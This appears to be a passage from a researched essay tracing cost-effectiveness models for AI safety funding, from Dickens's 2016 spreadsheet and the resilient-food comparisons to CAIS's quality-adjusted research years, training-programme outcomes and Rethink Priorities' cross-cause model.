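Buck Shlegeris, who later led the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought the model's probability of an AI catastrophe was too low. He wrote that averaging experts' answers, though it looks rigorous, is no better than judging whether chickens matter morally by counting American vegetarians. Dickens agreed that the experts were too optimistic, and said he had meant to enter a more pessimistic number but apparently hadn't.

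Shlegeris also objected to the model's estimate of the size of the field. He thought perhaps 50 people were working on AI safety, while the model's lower bound was 200. Dickens answered that the input was the size of the field when AGI arrives. He expected at least 200 researchers within twenty years and thought AGI unlikely before then.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, challenged many of the spreadsheet's assumptions about the future. For example, its figures implied that matter arranged to maximize pleasure would produce less pleasure than insects do. Dickens called this a mistake, accepted most of Shulman's other points and said he would change the spreadsheet. Another commenter noted that even a small yearly chance of extinction adds up over billions of years, which could make the future worth orders of magnitude less.

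Dickens replied that it hardly matters whether the future holds 10<sup>54</sup> or 10<sup>55</sup> units of value, because the prior largely determines the result. The formula from the worked example supports this. With σ = 0.5 and an error of 2, it gives the estimate 6% of the weight and the prior 94%. Making the future ten times as valuable raises the posterior by only 15%, and doubling the probability of catastrophe raises it by 4%. Shlegeris may well have been right about the survey, but a better number would barely have changed the result.

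### How much depends on the prior

The choice of prior matters far more. Dickens had tried several on the same set of estimates, again as multiples of cash transfers:

| Prior | Malaria nets (estimate 11, error 0.3) | Campaigns for caged hens (estimate 20,000, error 0.8) | Existential risk (estimate 10<sup>40</sup>, error 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 5.8 | 16 | 225 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9.0 | 419 | 10<sup>8</sup> |
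| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 10 | 2,231 | 2.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 7.7 | 186 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 9.4 | 2,667 | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> |

A Pareto distribution has a much fatter tail than a lognormal one, and a lower α makes it fatter. The result for nets varies by less than a factor of two, while the result for existential risk varies by 32 orders of magnitude, although the estimate and its error are the same in every row. Dickens called these figures expected values, but the lognormal ones are posterior medians. With σ = 0.5, the means are at most twice as high.

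Work on existential risk still ranks first in every row, even with the narrowest prior, because 10<sup>40</sup> is so large. But if the error were about 4 orders of magnitude instead of 2, the narrowest prior would bring this work down to about the level of nets. Dickens gave 2 as an approximate figure, and nobody can check it against past results.

He had little evidence for the prior either. He thought a lognormal curve made sense if the effects of an action multiply as they spread, but he called his arguments for it weak. Published estimates for health programmes roughly fitted the curve, but he thought them too inaccurate to rely on. So he chose partly by looking at the results. He rejected the Pareto prior because one version made a dollar for AI safety worth $94,200,000,000,000,000 in cash transfers, which he found implausible. He admitted that this "begs the question a bit". A commenter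 on *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* objected that such a model only predicts whether its user will find an ordinary expected value calculation convincing.

Dickens had firmer intuitions about nets, and thought a dollar spent on them was worth $6 to $8 of cash transfers. With a lognormal prior, the posterior mean for nets falls in that range when σ is between about 0.44 and 0.58. In the worked example, AI safety overtakes nets only when σ reaches about 0.62, so a donor who shares his intuition and uses a lognormal prior would choose nets, though by a small margin when σ is near 0.58. But his intuition also fits a Pareto prior with α = 2, which puts nets at 7.7 times cash. That prior rates work on existential risk at 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> times cash, compared with a few hundred times for the lognormal prior with σ = 0.5.

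A narrow prior also implies that humanity's future will be small or that nobody can affect it, a conclusion known as the Charity Doomsday Argument. At σ = 0.5, the chance that an intervention is 10,000 times as good as the median is less than one in a quadrillion. But if humanity has a vast future and people can protect it, for instance by deflecting asteroids, some interventions should be at least that good. According to a commenter on *On Priors*, Karnofsky avoided this conclusion by comparing charities with all their indirect effects included, since a vast future makes most charities more valuable. Dickens could not use that answer because he measured everything against the direct benefits of cash.

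## 2018 to 2022: AI safety compared with preparing for other catastrophes

Dickens needed a value for humanity's whole future (*V*) to compare AI safety with cash transfers, but *V* cancels out when both options protect that future. David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg, Ross Tieman and Joshua Pearce published two Monte Carlo comparisons of this kind.

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared AI safety with preparing for a collapse of industry, for example after an extreme solar storm or a cyberattack on power grids. The preparations were a backup shortwave radio network, tested instructions for tasks such as making hand tools, and government plans. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compared AI safety with research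 on foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and bacteria that digest natural gas. These foods could feed people if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for years.

The authors were not neutral. Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on both kinds of preparation, and Tieman worked there too. Two of the four authors had also published on AI safety.

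### The AI safety submodel

Both papers use a submodel that the Oxford Prioritisation Project built in 2017 to evaluate an AI safety charity, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The project drew on earlier work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg also worked. In the food paper, the calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the risk from AI in two ways. The first multiplies the total existential risk over the next 100 years (16% on average) by AI's share of it (26%), which gives about 4%. The second is a direct estimate of 8%. The first gets two-thirds of the weight, so the combined risk is about 5.4%.
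2. Estimate how much of that risk one more researcher removes. The authors expect about 500 safety researchers by the time dangerous systems arrive, and assume that doubling their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes.
3. Multiply by 2.3, because each newcomer eventually brings others into the field.
4. Divide by $6 million, the cost of a researcher for a whole career.

Returns in the second step are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of the field achieves the same amount. The first newcomer then does 1 / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 times as much good as the average of the 500 who would double it. With the mean of each input, the reduction in risk per dollar is

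5.4% × 3% × 1.44 / 500 × 2.3 / $6,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>−12</sup>

or one basis point for about $56 million. Dickens's inputs gave $450,000. Most of the gap comes from the cost of a researcher, which is 60 times higher here, and from the effect of doubling the field, which is about nine times smaller.

In the simulation, 90% of the results fall between 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> and 1 × 10<sup>−11</sup> per dollar. The midpoint of that range on a log scale is one basis point for about $220 million. The results in the industry paper are about half as high. Denkenberger and colleagues converted the submodel's results into lives. If an AI catastrophe would kill 9 billion people, AI safety saves an expected life for between $16 and $12,000. They judged this generally cheaper than GiveWell's charities, whose cost they put at $900 to $7,000 per life.

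These results describe a dollar given after AI safety has already received $3 billion, which is what 500 researchers cost at $6 million each.

### First and last dollars

The authors assumed logarithmic returns for preparation too, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. People had spent less than $1 million on resilient foods, and the authors proposed spending roughly $100 million, so the first new dollar is worth about 100 times as much as the last. For loss of industry, past spending was under $100,000 and the proposed total was $30 million or $50 million, which makes the first new dollar worth 300 to 500 times as much as the last.

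### The two sets of inputs

Each paper has two versions. Sandberg chose the inputs for one. For the other, Denkenberger combined his own estimates with answers from a survey or poll. These are the mean inputs for resilient foods:

| | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war, chance per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of humanity's future potential from such a war | 42% | 7% |
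| Sudden 10% fall in world food production, chance per year | 3% | 0.9% |
| Loss of future potential from such a fall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the loss from nuclear war that the spending prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |

ALLFED sent the survey to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes, and eight replied. Two of the eight co-wrote the paper and four were affiliated with ALLFED, though these groups may overlap. Each of the model's 32,000 runs uses one of the answers, picked at random, instead of a curve fitted to them.

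For the industry paper, Denkenberger and his co-authors polled the audience of a talk at the 2018 Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco. Respondents chose among four ranges for how much of humanity's potential a global loss of industry would destroy. Half chose "10% to 100%", which the authors recorded as 30%. The mean was 16%, compared with Sandberg's 7%. The two sets of estimates differ more on how much of the loss about $30 million of preparation would prevent, with the poll implying 40% and Sandberg estimating 3%. The poll had no question about losing a tenth of the world's industry, so the authors reused the food survey's estimate of 13% for a 10% fall in food production.

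### Results

The table shows how often preparation was more cost-effective than AI safety in the simulations. The ratio of means, in brackets, is the mean cost-effectiveness of preparation divided by that of AI safety.

| | First dollar | Average dollar | Last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods, survey version | 98% (400) | 92% (20) | 84% (6) |
| Resilient foods, Sandberg's version | 99% (100) | 97% (10) | 93% (3 or 4) |
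| Loss of industry, poll version | over 99% (5,000) | 95% (100) | 88% (20) |
| Loss of industry, Sandberg's version | 99% (20) | 76% (0.2) | 50% (0.05) |

(The food paper gives both 3 and 4 for the last dollar in Sandberg's version. The abstract of the preprint, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, has slightly different probabilities: 99% and 86% for the survey version, and 99% and 95% for Sandberg's.)

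An intervention can do better in most draws and still have the lower mean. In the earlier example, AI safety beat malaria nets in only 32% of draws but had six times their mean. Similarly, for the average dollar in Sandberg's version of the industry model, preparation beats AI safety in 76% of draws. Its mean is only a fifth of AI safety's, because the AI safety results are more spread out and include some very high ones.

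The authors trust the probabilities more than the ratios of means, because a few extreme draws can change a ratio of means a great deal. But the probability that one option beats another doesn't measure the size of the difference, so a donor who wants to do the most good on average still needs the ratio.

They had good reason to distrust the ratios. If the results for preparation are roughly lognormal, the published figures for resilient foods imply a mean for AI safety of about 2.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> per dollar. That is more than twice the submodel's own 95th percentile, so a small share of the draws must account for most of the mean. One possible cause is the number of researchers, which is drawn from a normal distribution with a 90% range of 90 to 1,000. Unless the modellers truncated it, about 2% of draws fall below zero and a few fall just above it. A draw of five researchers, for example,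 would make one more look enormously valuable. If these draws inflate the mean, the ratios understate the case for preparation.

### How easily the ranking reverses

To test the ranking for the first dollar, the authors moved the inputs for preparation to their pessimistic ends, the 5th or 95th percentile, until AI safety had the higher mean. For resilient foods, this took five inputs in Sandberg's version and three in the survey version: the chance of nuclear war, the harm from a 10% fall in food production, and the share of the damage from nuclear war that research would prevent. For loss of industry, it took four inputs in Sandberg's version and seven in the poll version.

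The authors called their conclusion robust, but they ran this test only for the first dollar, where preparation has the largest lead, and they didn't test the AI inputs. For the last dollar in Sandberg's industry version, AI safety's mean cost-effectiveness is already 20 times higher without any changes.

The structure of the model can matter as much as its inputs. In an earlier forum post, *Should we be spending no less on alternate foods*, Denkenberger counted only the chance that civilisation would collapse and never recover. The last dollar of $100 million spent on resilient foods was about half as good as a dollar spent on AI safety. The 2022 paper also counted other lasting harms, such as worse values after a catastrophe, and in its survey version the last dollar for resilient foods was 6 times as good. The AI submodel had also changed, so the added harms may not account for the whole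 difference.

### The Unjournal's evaluations

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, chose the food paper for its first evaluation (Reinstein 2023, *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*). Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, rated the paper 40 out of 100. Anca Hanea, who studies how to use expert judgement in risk analysis, gave it 80, and the political scientist Scott Janzwood gave it 65.

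Bates objected to using AI safety as the yardstick and wanted a comparison with doing nothing. A mediocre case for resilient foods could look excellent beside a poor case for AI safety, and resilient foods could even do harm and still come out ahead if AI safety did more harm. In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) instead used the estimated cost-effectiveness of Open Philanthropy's last dollar, $200 trillion per world saved. By their calculation, resilient foods were about 10,000 times as cost-effective. But this benchmark is about 90 times less cost-effective than the middle of their own range for AI safety, and it doesn't address the possibility of harm. The food model deducts a few percent in case a backup food supply makes governments less careful about nuclear weapons, but assumes that the overall effect is good.

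Bates also had doubts about the survey. It had only eight answers, and the authors could have rerun the model without those from ALLFED. Bates described Sandberg's version as a survey with one respondent, who was himself an author and had probably seen the other inputs. The authors replied that Sandberg had not seen them, but accepted that well-known earlier estimates could have influenced everyone in such a small field.

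Bates also questioned the cost, finding it absurd on its face that $86 million could prevent about 40% of the long-term damage from a nuclear war. The estimate seemed to leave out the cost of spreading the knowledge and to assume that food distribution would survive the war. The authors agreed that the cost was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They added that they had left out some routes to nuclear war, such as a deliberate attack or a conflict with China, and that including these would make preparation more valuable.

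Another dispute directly affects the first-dollar results. Bates argued that if the money pays for inventing a food, the first dollar achieves nothing, because all the value comes when the invention is complete. The authors answered that early research is cheap and raises the chance of success, and that a year's work had already helped them identify the most promising foods. This is a reason to expect high early returns, but it doesn't show that they follow a logarithmic curve, the only kind the authors tried. Bates also criticised them for not discounting future costs and benefits, a step they left for future work.

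Bates thought the test with pessimistic inputs was clever but overconfident, because a single input could reverse the ranking if its true value were far enough outside the range tested. Bates also warned that the probability of winning can make a poor option look better than it is if its effects are very uncertain. If an option usually loses, widening the range of its possible results moves its chance of winning towards 50%, even though its typical result is no better.

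Hanea questioned the assumption that the two risks are independent. The authors agreed that they probably interact, for example if a nuclear war destroys chip factories or if armies use AI in nuclear command. Janzwood worried that policymakers would mistake a figure like 84% for the result of repeated trials. He considered the authors' conflict of interest hard to avoid, since the people who know a subject well enough to model it often work on it.

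On its website, ALLFED uses the 84% figure to suggest that resilient foods "should be a top priority". The authors told the evaluators that they wanted more money for resilient foods, not less for AI safety. In the forum version of the industry paper, Denkenberger and colleagues wrote that AI safety was more important overall and should receive more money in total.

An estimate from outside ALLFED was much less favourable to resilient foods. In a forum post, *Speedrun demonstrate the ability to rapidly scale food*, Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities estimated that a resilient-food pilot would reduce existential risk at a cost of about $260 million per basis point. She called this extremely rough, and her 70% interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The middle of the range in the food paper's survey version is about $1.6 million per basis point. On Buhl's figure, resilient foods would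 be about as cost-effective as AI safety is at the middle of the submodel's range. However, she evaluated one kind of project, while the paper covers a whole programme of research and planning.

### AI inputs that are out of date

The food paper estimated that spending on AI safety was about $10 million a year and would eventually total $3 billion. The total now looks likely to be much higher, especially if it includes the pay of safety staff at AI companies. If returns are logarithmic, a total of $30 billion instead of $3 billion would make the next dollar for AI safety worth a tenth as much. Preparation's cost-effectiveness relative to AI safety would then be ten times higher.

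The risk in the submodel is about 5%, but later estimates by experts and forecasters range from below 1% to well above 10%. A risk of 20% would make AI safety nearly four times as cost-effective.

The papers also assumed that AGI was probably decades away and that preparation would lose its value once AGI arrived, because AGI would either destroy humanity or provide much better ways to survive a disaster. Sandberg nevertheless assumed that resilient-food research would stay useful for 75 years on average. If AGI arrives in ten years, which looks far more plausible now than it did in 2022, the benefits shrink by a factor of about seven. The ratio for the last dollar then drops from 3 or 4 to about 0.5, making AI safety more cost-effective. The ratio for the first dollar drops from 100 to about 13, so preparation remains more cost-effective there. But ALLFED has since spent more money, so its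 next dollar is no longer the first dollar in the model.

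## 2023: counting research years produced by training programmes

The AI submodel that Denkenberger and colleagues used directly estimates the share of risk that one extra researcher removes. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does safety research and trains researchers, published models that estimate only how much research a training programme produces, leaving out the effect of that research on risk. CAIS wanted the models to help it choose between programmes such as courses, prizes and conference events.

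The inputs came from CAIS staff and surveys of people who run such programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) calls them "first-pass guesses", most made after a moment's thought and then adjusted for consistency. The modellers treated quantities such as working hours as distributions, but their main tables give only expected values.

### The quality-adjusted research year

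One quality-adjusted research year (QARY) is 2,000 hours of work done today by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. (Adversarial robustness means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.) For each departure from this standard, the model multiplies the hours by a weight.

| Factor | What counts as 1 | Other values |
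|---|---|---|
| Labour | 40 hours a week for 50 weeks | In proportion to hours |
| Type of researcher | Research scientist | Professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Average in machine learning research | 0.9 to 1.5 in the student programmes |
| Relevance of the topic | Adversarial robustness | 0 for topics of limited relevance, 10 for trojans |
| Productivity | The researcher's own peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
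| Time | Research done today | 20% less for each year of delay |
| Staying in AI | Certain to stay | The chance of still working in AI that year |

(Trojans are hidden triggers that make an AI model misbehave when they appear in its input.)

The first weight in the formula for a person, the type of researcher, is called scientist-equivalence. A professor's weight of 10 means that CAIS would trade ten hours of a scientist's work for one hour of a professor's, if the two were otherwise alike. The expected output of one participant is the product of all seven factors, added up over 60 years:

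QARYs per participant = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>60</sup> labour × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying d*t*

The model calculates research years with and without the programme, and counts only the difference. Cost-effectiveness is this difference divided by the cost in millions of dollars.

In CAIS's simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would work on adversarial robustness from year 2 to year 60. The expected output is therefore 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student. Without the programme, they would work on topics with a relevance of 0 and produce no QARYs. The programme therefore adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

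### From 24 students to 340 QARYs per million dollars

The real programmes need more steps. One of them gave stipends to undergraduates for research on the safety of machine learning (ML), at a cost of $50,000:

1. The modellers first applied the simple example's 1.16 QARYs per student and got 28 QARYs, which implies about 24 students.
2. They then replaced the flat 2% with separate chances that a student pursues ML safety seriously, enters a top PhD programme and finds a job at a strong research institution. A new PhD graduate counts as 0.67 scientists on average, partly because a few become professors. The total rose to 130.
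3. Next came ability and relevance. The students' ability was about average, so nearly all the change came from moving them to more relevant topics. The total rose to 900.
4. Finally, they adjusted for productivity, the chance of leaving AI and the time discount. The total fell to 17.

Dividing 17 QARYs by $0.05 million gives 340 QARYs per million dollars. Each student adds about 0.7 QARYs, as much as an average scientist working on adversarial robustness today produces in eight or nine months.

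The last step removes 98% of the total, mostly because of the discount. A student's 58 years of research, from year 2 to year 60, are worth only 2.9 years of research today when discounted at 20% a year. Students who take a PhD first reach their full weight even later.

### The published results

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For students** | | | |
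| Atlas Fellowship (ten days for high-school students, with a scholarship) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in ML safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| **For professionals** | | | |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large ML conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
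| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| **Baselines** | | | |
| Paying a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Paying a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

Atlas comes last mainly because of its cost. The published steps imply about $80,000 per participant, compared with $2,000 for the stipends. Atlas's organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs, so the modellers leaned towards optimistic guesses. They counted only technical safety research, although Atlas had broader aims. The summer course did badly because it barely changed what its students would work on later. CAIS had already replaced it with another course.

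The professional events have tiny effects on each person but cost little, at about $15 per person for the social, $200 for the workshop and $300 for the prize. The social also attracted many professors, whose work counts ten times as much as a scientist's. A commenter who looked through the code calculated that the social raised the average relevance of attendees' research by about 25% and produced roughly half a QARY per attendee, which the commenter found surprising for a single event. The commenter also noticed that the code divided by 400 attendees in one place while other inputs implied about 312.

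CAIS did not conclude that it should hold only socials, because it could not expect the same return if it spent a million dollars on events that cost $5,200 each. It also modelled a cheaper version of the workshop with $75,000 less in awards, which produced 250 QARYs instead of 360 but doubled the cost-effectiveness to 7,000.

Another commenter asked how one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 years in the baselines. The scientist is ten times as able as the average and works on trojans, which have a relevance of 10. Multiplying these gives 100, and small deductions for time and productivity reduce it to 84. The PhD student has the same ability and topic, but a student's work has a tenth of the weight of a scientist's, and the student's productivity is about half its later peak.

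A third commenter reported that every ability variable in the parameter files was set to 1, and asked where the factor of ten came from. Nobody answered. A total of 84 is hard to reach without that factor, so the code may apply it somewhere else. If the factor doesn't belong in the model, paying a scientist produces about 17 QARYs per million dollars instead of 170, slightly fewer than the summer course.

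### Time and relevance

CAIS based the 20% discount on how research fields grow. If interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, had started a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. CAIS thought even 30% was plausible. Others believe the most useful safety work will need more advanced models and better concepts, which would make later research more valuable.

At a 20% annual discount rate, a research year today is worth six research years eight years from now, about when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD. For someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, a research year today is worth only 0.23 of a research year then. The two views differ by a factor of about 26 on the value of that later research relative to research today.

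The discount has little effect on comparisons among the professional programmes, because they all influence research immediately. Among the student programmes, it mostly affects the university group, which includes PhD students. That group ranks first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones. Comparisons between student and professional programmes are much less stable. The social was 22 times as cost-effective as the stipends before the final step and 85 times as cost-effective afterwards.

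The model also assumes that human research keeps its value for decades. If AI systems took over safety research ten years after a programme, a scientist who started full-time research right after the programme would keep about 89% of the discounted value of a long career, but a student who started in year eight would keep only 36%. This possibility is another reason to favour professionals, and it is a stronger reason now than it was in 2023.

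The relevance weights have even larger effects. According to CAIS, switching between two plausible sets of weights could change a programme's result by a factor of 1,000. One of its hypothetical programmes, a prize for work on making AI systems averse to seeking power, cost slightly less than the trojan prize, and its topic had a weight of 100 rather than 10. It produced 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the trojan prize.

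Other inputs mattered less. The modellers made the gap in value between scientists and other researchers about three times larger or smaller, and varied wages, fixed costs and job prospects. Among the student programmes, only the university group's cost-effectiveness changed by a factor of three or more.

For the professional programmes, CAIS estimated relevance by asking organisers what participants worked on and how the event might have changed it. The modellers admitted that this was not a robust method for such an important input, and recommended comparing participants' research before and after the event with that of a control group. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), collected the projects offered by four training programmes and labelled them by research theme. Data like this could replace the guesses about topics, but it doesn't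 measure how much an hour of research on each theme is worth.

### AI Safety Camp

When the consultancy Arb Research assessed AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks, it took the simpler approach of estimating the cost of producing one new researcher. The camp's organisers had commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors were former participants.

Arb looked up 101 participants from three online camps. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety afterwards but not before, not counting camp projects. Arb excluded those who already had research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed career. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. Arb settled on an estimate that 5% to 10% of participants become new researchers. At $60,000 to $300,000 per hundred participants, each new researcher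 costs between $6,000 and $60,000. Arb's two middle estimates were $12,000 and $30,000.

In the comments, Arb's analyst converted this into QARYs. If a new researcher does ten quality-adjusted years of work and costs $30,000, the camp produces 333 QARYs per million dollars. This is close to CAIS's result for the stipends, which was 340, but the analyst thought it was similar to the result for the summer course, which was 19.

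Another commenter replied that 333 was far too high by CAIS's own rules. With a 20% discount rate, even an endless career is worth only five years of research today, and CAIS counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. The analyst then cut the ten years to 4.5, assumed that half the new researchers would become scientists and ignored the rest, which gave about 75. A three-year delay before they start would halve that. But the result would be ten times higher if they work on topics with a relevance of 10 and the original ten years did not already include this. Depending on these choices, the camp ranks below the university group or above the stipends.

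### What happened to the trainees

More recent outcome data could replace some of CAIS's guesses about careers. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked what 17 programmes publish about their results. None had compared its participants with similar non-participants, and only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims. The table includes some of her figures, along with others from the programmes and from Arb.

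| Programme | Outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, a research fellowship with mentors | About 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety | The organisation's own figure |
| BlueDot Impact's 2022 course | 123 of 342 work on AI safety about full-time, up from 18 at the start | Web searches and a survey, both by BlueDot |
| BlueDot Impact, recent courses | 25% find "impactful roles" within six months | No published definition or method |
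| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni have worked in AI safety or security | Recruitment posts |
| Talos Fellowship | 58 of 83 alumni placed | An appeal for donations |
| AI Safety Camp, three online camps | 8 of 101 plausibly changed career | Publication records, checked by Arb |

The cost per new researcher depends heavily on how many students would have entered the field anyway. BlueDot's 2022 course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. If the course is credited with all 105 people who moved into AI safety, each cost about £1,400. But 85 of them already wanted such a career when they applied. BlueDot believes that most of the other 20 would not be in the field without the course. If only those 20 are counted, each cost £7,500. The organisation has since grown a great deal, and BlueDot Impact reports having raised $71 million and trained over 10,000 people in 2026.

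MATS is far more expensive. In MATS's appeal for its 2026 programmes, Ryan Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. If 80% of the new fellows go on to work in AI safety, that is $51,000 for each person who does. The $40,800 may not include the funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which about 75% of fellows take. Costs have probably risen since. In summer 2026 a fellow received $15,000 and a $12,000 budget for computing. The winter 2027 programme offers $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing, which could come to about $62,000 over twelve weeks, before housing, meals and staff.

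In a reply to Thomas-Walters, Kidd said MATS's main aim was to get strong people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. MATS doesn't claim that its fellows would otherwise have stayed out of the field. In its 2024 alumni analysis, 10% of respondents said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. At CAIS's discount rate of 20% a year, starting a long career one year earlier adds a fifth of that career's value, so five people who each start a year earlier add as much as one new researcher.

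Of the 123 alumni who responded to a MATS survey in the third quarter of 2025, 32 said they had been helped by better research or technical skills, 30 by a stronger CV, 24 by professional connections and 21 by a reference from a mentor. A stronger CV or a reference can help one person get a job that someone equally good would otherwise have taken, which adds little research to the field. Dickens's 2016 model included an adjustment for this, but the QARY formula does not. MATS describes the survey as an upper bound on its impact, because successful alumni are more likely to respond.

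Participants' own estimates of what they would have done without a programme are also weak evidence. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that 19 people on a part-time course gave themselves an average 41.8% chance of finishing the same curriculum alone, but none of them had tried both ways. Thomas-Walters noted that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and suspected that people so motivated would often have entered the field anyway.

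Thomas-Walters proposed comparing people who only just got into a programme with people who only just missed out, and checking how many in each group were working on AI safety eighteen months after the decision. The programmes already have application scores, and careers are mostly visible online. Individual cohorts are too small, so several programmes would have to pool their data. A commenter who had worked with the training organisation ML4Good objected that the top three participants in a group of fifteen often have more impact than the other twelve combined, and this comparison would leave them out. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. The comparison would be more useful for deciding whether to admit ten more people than for deciding whether a programme should exist.

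Hiring also limits what more training can achieve. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that very selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out and that AI automation was raising the standard new researchers have to meet. CAIS's 2023 career probabilities may therefore be too high for people who finish training now, particularly if the number of graduates has grown faster than the number of jobs.

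### Counting minutes watched

*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) applies the same idea to outreach. It multiplies the minutes people spend watching a channel by three weights: how influential the audience is, how well the videos convey their message, and how closely that message matches the donor's own views. It then divides the result by the cost, including the creators' unpaid time.

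Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and advertising on YouTube about 8. The figures for channels are averages, not estimates of what the next dollar would produce.

One creator disputed both the data and the weights. Using the viewing time and costs the creator considered correct raised the score for their short videos from 18 to 389. Abramovitch defended the higher cost because it included weeks of unpaid work. The creator also pointed out that the model credited one podcast with all 17 million views of its parent channel, when the podcast had about 1 million. Such errors are easy to correct once noticed, but the weights are harder to settle because the scale for how well a video conveys its message uses the work of one YouTuber, Robert Miles, as its standard.

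*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* (2025) accepts the three weights but objects to counting minutes at all. If the aim is to make people act, a viewer who watches for an hour and does nothing matters less than one who watches for five minutes and changes careers.

### Research years or reduced risk

The same objection applies to QARYs, since a programme can produce many research years that do nothing to make AI safer. CAIS chose the unit because its parts are easier to measure than risk, so organisers can learn sooner how to improve a programme. Estimating basis points of risk would also require strong assumptions about how research improves safety.

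But the relevance weights already contain some of those assumptions. Giving trojans a weight of 10 treats an hour spent on them as worth ten hours on adversarial robustness, presumably because it does more to reduce risk. Researchers also disagree about whether some work helps at all. Kidd gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (training AI models on people's ratings of their answers), which some researchers think is bad for safety. The lowest weight that CAIS describes is 0, so its published results don't subtract anything for research that increases risk, or for graduates who go on to make AI more powerful.

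The unit works best for comparing similar programmes. If Atlas and the stipends produce researchers who work on the same topics, any error in the value of those topics affects both programmes equally. The stipends scored 72 times as high as Atlas. Doubts about whether trojan research reduces risk are no reason to reverse that order, but errors in the cost and career estimates could reverse it.

The QARY is much less useful for comparing research with other work. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, alumni of its programmes went on to Google DeepMind and the US Senate, among other places. A job in the Senate produces no QARYs, however much it affects the law. CAIS recognised this as the unit's most important limitation and suggested setting a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goals, but setting that rate requires the judgement about risk that QARYs were meant to avoid.

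## Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model of 2023

In November 2023 Rethink Priorities released the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model (CCM), a web tool that estimates the effect of safety work on risk, which CAIS had left out, and everything else needed to compare AI safety with malaria nets. Users can replace its inputs with their own ranges. The CCM is part of *Causes and uncertainty*, a Rethink Priorities research series on whether donors who maximise expected value must put existential risk ahead of everything else. Dickens, who wrote the 2016 spreadsheet, helped to build the CCM as a contractor.

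### Three submodels and one unit

The CCM has separate submodels for global health, animal welfare and existential risk. All three give results in DALYs averted, or an equivalent amount of welfare, per additional $1,000 spent.

The health submodel is the simplest. It takes estimates from GiveWell and similar sources and puts a loose range around each one. Vasco Grilo, a forum author, pointed out that its default for cash transfers was 2 DALYs per $1,000, although Rethink Priorities had calculated 1.2 from GiveWell's figures. Derek Shiller, who wrote the post introducing the CCM, replied that the health figures were accurate only to roughly an order of magnitude.

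The inputs to the animal submodel include the number of farmed animals, the share a campaign affects, how much their lives improve, and the cost. The submodel then discounts the benefit by the probability that the species is sentient and by its capacity for welfare compared with a human's.

The existential risk submodel counts years of human life. It covers extinction and smaller catastrophes that kill many people. A project can change the risk for a few decades but not permanently, so its value comes from getting humanity through that period.

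(A further module evaluates research into better health and animal programmes. The value of such research depends on the chance of finding an improvement, the chance that funders adopt it, and how much money they then move. AI safety research belongs to the existential risk submodel instead.)

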